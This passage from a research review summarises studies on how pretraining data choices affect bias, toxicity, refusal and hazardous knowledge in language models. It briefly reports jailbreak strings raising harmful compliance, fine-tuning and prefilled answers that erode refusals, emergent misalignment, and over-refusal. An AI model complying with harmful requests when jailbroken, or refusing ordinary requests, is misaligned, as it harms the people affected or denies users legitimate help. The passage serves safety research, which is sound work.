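This comparison matters because models with better language ability tend to score as more biased. The researchers found a correlation of 0.75 between the two across 16 standard models. Any change that makes a model worse could therefore seem to reduce its bias. Both filtered models lost about the same amount of language ability, so the difference in bias must come from which sentences the researchers removed.

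Toxic sentences probably mention women, ethnic minorities and other groups more often than the average sentence, so removing those sentences may also remove more text about these groups. The insults themselves may therefore not have caused the bias. A stricter control would remove non-toxic sentences about the same groups.

In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 rewrite toxic sentences politely while preserving their meaning, and dropped only the few it couldn't fix. This reduced bias surprisingly little. Perhaps the polite versions still expressed the same stereotypes, although the researchers suggest that the rewriting may have brought Llama's own biases into the corpus.

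### Who disappears with the filtered text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) examines which people's mentions filters remove from web text. The researchers took five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in the database Wikidata. They then applied seven filters that developers have used. Some remove sentences that contain listed words or that a classifier marks as toxic, while others remove documents that don't resemble a high-quality source.

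The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term and includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| FastText hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
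| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Filters meant to remove harmful text removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, which the researchers see as a systematic problem. The effect on the overall balance was small. By their counts, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock filter. The OpenWebText quality filter raised women's share to 24.7% because it removed so many mentions of men. But quality filters are a poor way to remove harmful text. Of the sentences that other filters marked as harmful, about 90% passed the Wikipedia filter and 69% passed the OpenWebText filter.

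The harm filters removed mentions of people in some occupations more than others. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. Removing these mentions makes women slightly rarer in the data, but it also weakens the stereotypical link between women and pornography.

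Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train any models, but an older experiment did, using stronger filtering. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with high toxicity scores. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Models trained on filtered text were worse than the unfiltered model at predicting all kinds of text, especially tweets in African-American English and text about women and ethnic minorities. The unfiltered model had predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well.

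These results don't contradict those of Trhlik and colleagues, because a model can predict text about a group poorly without being prejudiced against it. But a developer who filters strictly to reduce stereotypes may get a model that knows less about the people the filtering was meant to protect.

### Balancing groups, associations and sources

A developer can balance how often each group appears, or what the text associates with it. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define these as two kinds of bias, which for a single group and trait are:

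representation bias = |intended share of the group − its actual share|

association bias = |P(trait | group) − P(trait | everyone else)|

Suppose a dataset has 800 pictures of men, 80 of them pilots, and 200 pictures of women, 4 of them pilots. Including each picture of a woman four times gives 800 pictures of each, which removes the representation bias. But 10% of the men and 2% of the women are still pilots, so the association bias remains 8 percentage points. To reduce it, the developer would need to add pictures of women pilots or remove pictures of men pilots.

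Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, and balanced how often each gender appeared in the data and how often it appeared with each occupation. This reduced both kinds of bias in the models, but not enough to make them fair. The models' overall bias toward men or women depended mostly on the last data they were trained on, even if that was only the final 10%. Associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late. A short correction at the end of training may therefore fix a model's overall bias toward men, but it would do less to fix an association between pilots and men.

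Trhlik and colleagues balanced text in a similar way by adding a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders swapped. If the corpus contains "she is a nurse", it then also contains "he is a nurse", so both genders are mentioned equally often and with the same associations. This made the corpus 59% larger and clearly limited the model's bias. Adding the same number of ordinary duplicates, chosen at random, reduced bias only a little. Four training runs with different random seeds gave similar results for the swapped text.

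Having a language model rewrite passages with a different gender or race changed 85% of the corpus and produced an even larger reduction. Earlier research had found a similar benefit for RoBERTa, which takes far more computing power to train. Trhlik and colleagues still consider their small models a way to find promising methods, which researchers then need to confirm on larger ones.

A developer can also directly cap the share of negative sentences about each group. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues classified sentences about different groups in Common Crawl text as positive, neutral or negative. More than 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, a higher rate than for any other racial or ethnic group they examined. They then removed negative sentences until these made up at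 most 1% of the sentences about each group.

The word "supremacist" became 19% as likely as before to appear in a sentence about white people, and "terrorist" 46% as likely in a sentence about Arabs. Positive associations remained or grew slightly, with "generosity" up to 12% more likely in sentences about Arabs. Because the classifier labels whole sentences, "Not every white person is racist" counts as neutral and stays in the data. Udagawa and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered data because of the cost, so they showed only that the associations in the text became weaker.

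A cap on each source's share works less directly because, as with stances, it changes how much text each source contributes but not how that text describes a group. To reduce the proportion of sentences about white people that are negative from 20% to 1% by changing only the sources' shares, a developer would need sources in which at most 1% of such sentences are negative, and would have to take nearly all text about white people from them.

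## Harmful text, toxicity and refusal

Training data could change how toxic a model's writing is without changing whether it refuses harmful requests, or the reverse, so each behaviour needs its own evidence. For example, a model might politely explain how to break into a neighbour's email account, or it might refuse and insult the user. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing toxic sentences made a small model less prone to stereotypes, but this doesn't show that either behaviour changed.

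### Removing whole sources from the Pile

Few researchers have removed an entire source from a corpus and then measured what the model writes. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, did this with the Pile. They sorted its 22 sources into nine groups and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all of them. They then trained nine more models, each without one group, and didn't replace the missing text.

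The researchers measured toxic output by giving the models prompts likely to elicit it and scoring the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They measured how well the models recognise toxicity by fine-tuning each one on labelled examples and testing it on others. The table shows the average change relative to the model trained on the whole Pile.

| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Change in recognising toxicity | Change in toxic output |
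|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 14.9% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Other academic text | 12.9% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Legal text | 9.0% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Social text | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

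Removing books reduced toxic output about three times as much as removing Common Crawl, which is four times as large. Books contained far more profane and sexual text than any other group, while Wikipedia had about half the average amount of profanity. As with stances, the effect depends on both the size of the removed source and how much its text differs from the rest.

Common Crawl, OpenWeb and books also mattered most for recognising toxicity and for answering ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that these sources cover so many subjects that more specialised ones can't replace them. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, whereas removing the academic group raised them by 2.2%. The same variety brings in toxic text, so a developer who cuts these sources loses useful material too.

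The effects on toxic output are uncertain because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. The 6.2% drop for books is an average of three tests. Most of it comes from one test, where the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score. Scores on the other two tests fell by about 2% and 4%.

A cap could increase the share of books, the most toxic source. Suppose a developer limited each of the nine groups to 15% and kept the total amount of text the same. Common Crawl and code would shrink, PubMed and the other academic papers would grow to the limit, and books would grow from 6.9% to 10.6% of the corpus. Wikipedia would grow by the same proportion, from 2.1% to 3.2%, so the net effect on toxic output is hard to predict.

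Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 by content. The model trained with their strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39% of the text, produced the least toxic output but was the worst at recognising toxicity. A model trained without the *least* toxic documents was the best at recognising it. Filtering out low-quality pages increased toxic output, perhaps because the classifier favoured text that resembles books. None of these experiments measured refusal.

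### Adding text from 4chan

The toxicity of a base model may matter less than how easily developers can remove it afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to C4. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on data that was 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% 4chan, training each version twice. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

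Base models generally became more toxic as 4chan's share rose. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which changes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as it writes. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. They then shifted the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers away from toxicity.

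The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts that includes toxic statements about minorities. The prediction error is for ordinary web text, and a higher error means the treatment damaged the model's general ability more.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, no 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
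|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the clean model.

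The advantage was less clear on a second set of prompts. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 14.3 for toxicity and had a prediction error of 2.85. The clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 with an error of 2.88, which is nearly the same trade-off.

Toxicity followed a similar pattern after ordinary post-training. After DPO, toxicity on Toxigen was 38.9 with no 4chan text, 27.5 at a 10% share and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. After SFT, it fell only from 39.3 to 37.5 between 0% and 15%. So the benefit doesn't require steering, though its size depends on the post-training method.

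#### Why toxic text might help

The proposed explanation is that a model represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this overlap as follows:

entanglement of concept i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of a concept. The result is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity also shifts them 8 units along the medicine direction, which could damage the model's medical answers. With an overlap of 0.3, they would shift only 3 units along the medicine direction.

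The researchers first tested this idea on a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. When they made some patterns rare in the training data, those patterns overlapped more with others. Adding examples reduced the overlap to near the average.

The classifiers detected toxicity better in the OLMo-1B model trained with a 25% share of 4chan text than in the one trained without it, by roughly one percentage point on average. The difference was greater among the most accurate heads, which matter most because steering used only 30 of the model's 384 heads. This supports the explanation, but it measures how well the classifiers detect toxicity rather than how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

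#### What one forum can show

The researchers used 4chan as a convenient source of toxic text and didn't compare it with an equal amount of polite forum text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding conversations, or more text about the minorities mentioned in Toxigen. Toxic text from many websites might also work just as well as text from one. If so, the total amount of toxic text would be what matters, and a cap on each source wouldn't control it.

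The best share may not apply to larger models either. At 25%, the corpus contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text. A 10% share of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage would be 550 billion tokens, about a hundred times as much. The share and the number of 4chan tokens rose together in this experiment, so the effect may have depended on the number, and a large model might need far less than 10%. Li, Chen and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

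They also tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests when given strings of text found by a method that searches for ones that make a model comply. Without steering, the clean model complied with 80% of 200 requests, and the model with 10% 4chan text complied with 82%. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap of 7.5 percentage points between the steered models is only 15 requests, so it could be due to chance. The steering also targeted toxicity rather than refusal.

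### Undesired answers in a synthetic world

A developer might also worry that bad examples in pretraining help bad behaviour spread later. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start to endorse extremist politics.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a small GPT-2 model and an artificial language. Each prompt contained a sequence of items from one of several topics, along with a task such as picking out one item. The researchers labelled one of each task's two possible answers as desired and the other as undesired. In the easiest task, the desired answer was the last item and the undesired answer was the first.

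They pretrained four models, with undesired answers in 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then fine-tuned each model to give desired answers on every topic and task. Finally, they trained it on 128 undesired answers for one task and one topic, and measured how often it gave undesired answers elsewhere.

When they used the easiest task for this last step, 15–18% of answers outside the task and topic just trained on were undesired, whatever the pretraining mixture. With the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of undesired answers in pretraining increased. More thorough learning in the last step doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate elsewhere also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the task and topic just trained on.

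This experiment and the 4chan experiment measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Li, Chen and colleagues measured how easily a developer can suppress a behaviour, while Askin and colleagues measured how far it spreads when someone reintroduces it. Suppression and spread might both be easier in a model that represents the behaviour clearly.

Even the lowest share, 32.5%, is much higher than the share of harmful text one would expect in a web corpus. The desired and undesired answers had no moral content, and the artificial language had topics but no publishers, so the experiment concerns the share of a behaviour, not of a source. Askin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in natural language.

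### Refusals before safety training

Language models can refuse harmful requests before post-training, although refusal is often described as something they learn during it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

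Chatbot output on the web could explain this, because people have posted many of ChatGPT's answers, including refusals, since its release in November 2022. The web text used to train LLaMA 1, one of the three models, all predates that release, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the refusals of the two newer models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, often resembled a chatbot's. Chatbot text may have influenced how the newer models refuse, but a model can learn to refuse without it.

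The newer models' pretraining data may also have differed from ordinary web text. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen 2's developers included example instructions and text generated by earlier models, and that Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text. One commenter suggested another explanation, that a base model would expect an "assistant" to have more scruples than a "henchman".

A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Because the refusal rate depends so much on the prompt, a difference in refusals between two base models can't reliably show the effect of their training data.

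None of these studies varied the amount of chatbot text. Chatbot text is spread over many websites, as Chinese state text is, so a cap on each website's share would barely limit it.

### Filtering harmful text and teaching refusal

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on pretraining data and refusal in *Safety Pretraining*. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After SFT that included about 10% refusal examples, all the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests, whichever selection they were pretrained on.

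The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harmfulness rating of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of text rated 1–3 added | 33.6% |
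| Refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think that a model must encounter harmful subjects to learn how to respond to them. The rewritten text presented such subjects with explanations and warnings. For the refusal data, they turned the most harmful web pages into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The moral education data presented similar lessons as articles.

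They describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, but by their figures the refusals reduced compliance more, by 8.5 percentage points compared with 5.1. They added the datasets one after another, so a different order might have produced different gains.

Another method added warning labels to harmful passages during pretraining. Combined with the other data, this cut compliance after the mathematics training to about 8%. Compliance was about 30% when the labels were used only during later fine-tuning.

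All these experiments changed the content of the training data, not the shares of its sources.

#### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Filtering can fail because a model may work out a harmful answer from facts that seem harmless on their own. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated the statement that drug B leads to heart failure as acceptable, since a patient may need to know about side effects, but treated naming drug B as harmful when the question was how to cause heart failure.

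Researchers removed every text that gave information in the harmful direction and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused direct requests. But it had learned the facts in the other direction and could reverse them, so when given the opening of an answer to continue, it gave harmful answers up to 30.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 43.2%.

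Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Keeping the facts and adding a short "safe" or "unsafe" judgement after each passage worked better, bringing the rates down to 7.6% and 2.2% with 75% accuracy on safe questions. A cap would have the same problem as the first filter, because it could reduce one source's instructions for causing harm while leaving the underlying facts in other sources.

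#### Removing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), but they measured knowledge rather than refusal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on biology questions related to weapons. In one version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

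The filtered model did much worse on these questions, with no clear loss of other knowledge. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. But the filtered model could use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. The model lacked the information but had no tendency to withhold it, and the researchers had not trained it to refuse anything.

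O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not from developing tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't require it. This would explain why removing 8% of documents can make a model ignorant of a subject, while removing harmful text in general doesn't teach it to refuse.

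The filter selected documents by their words, regardless of publisher. A cap on each source's share would leave some of the selected text in place and would also affect everything else those sources published.

### How many safety examples to use

The amount of refusal data in SFT may matter more than anything in pretraining, but a developer has to avoid needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. Maini and colleagues used 10% refusal data in SFT, which was enough to stop almost all compliance with direct harmful requests. They didn't try other shares, so their results don't show whether 2% would have been enough or whether 30% would have made the models refuse harmless questions.

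The researchers tested models on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful or controversial, and report that their pretraining method did not increase needless refusals. But elsewhere in the paper, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from such refusals. They compared pretraining methods while holding the share of refusal data in supervised fine-tuning roughly constant.

Released models vary a great deal in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one Mistral model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this variation comes from the number of refusal examples.

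*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its models, explains that much of the safety data shows refusals, so the developers balance it with helpful answers to legitimate requests to keep the model from refusing too often.

The overall share of refusals can hide an imbalance within a subject. Suppose a developer has 10,000 SFT examples, and the 1,000 that concern drugs or weapons are all refusals. Refusals make up 10% of the data but 100% of the examples on those subjects, so the model may learn to decline any question that mentions a drug. Adding 1,000 helpful answers to harmless questions about drugs and weapons would reduce the overall share only to 9.1%, but the share within those subjects to 50%. A similar imbalance may explain why models trained on WildChat gave so many neutral answers to political questions.

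### Blocking whole websites

Developers use source labels to remove some harmful text. According to *Command A*, Cohere first removes websites known for child sexual abuse material or other sexual content, then uses a classifier on the remaining pages. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls lists of blocked websites an efficient first safeguard, but warns that they can accidentally exclude a lot of data.

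Blocking a site works best when nearly all its content is of the same kind, as on a pornography site. It works badly for advice on fraud or poisons, which can appear on a general forum, in a novel or in a medical reference work. A moderate cap is less useful in either case, because a developer would normally exclude a site they considered harmful as a whole, and a cap on a mixed site would remove harmless and harmful pages alike.

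Developers also currently teach refusal mainly after pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers removed duplicates and sexual content from its pretraining data. To teach the model safety principles, they trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on dedicated data, then trained the final model to learn from both that copy and a more general one.
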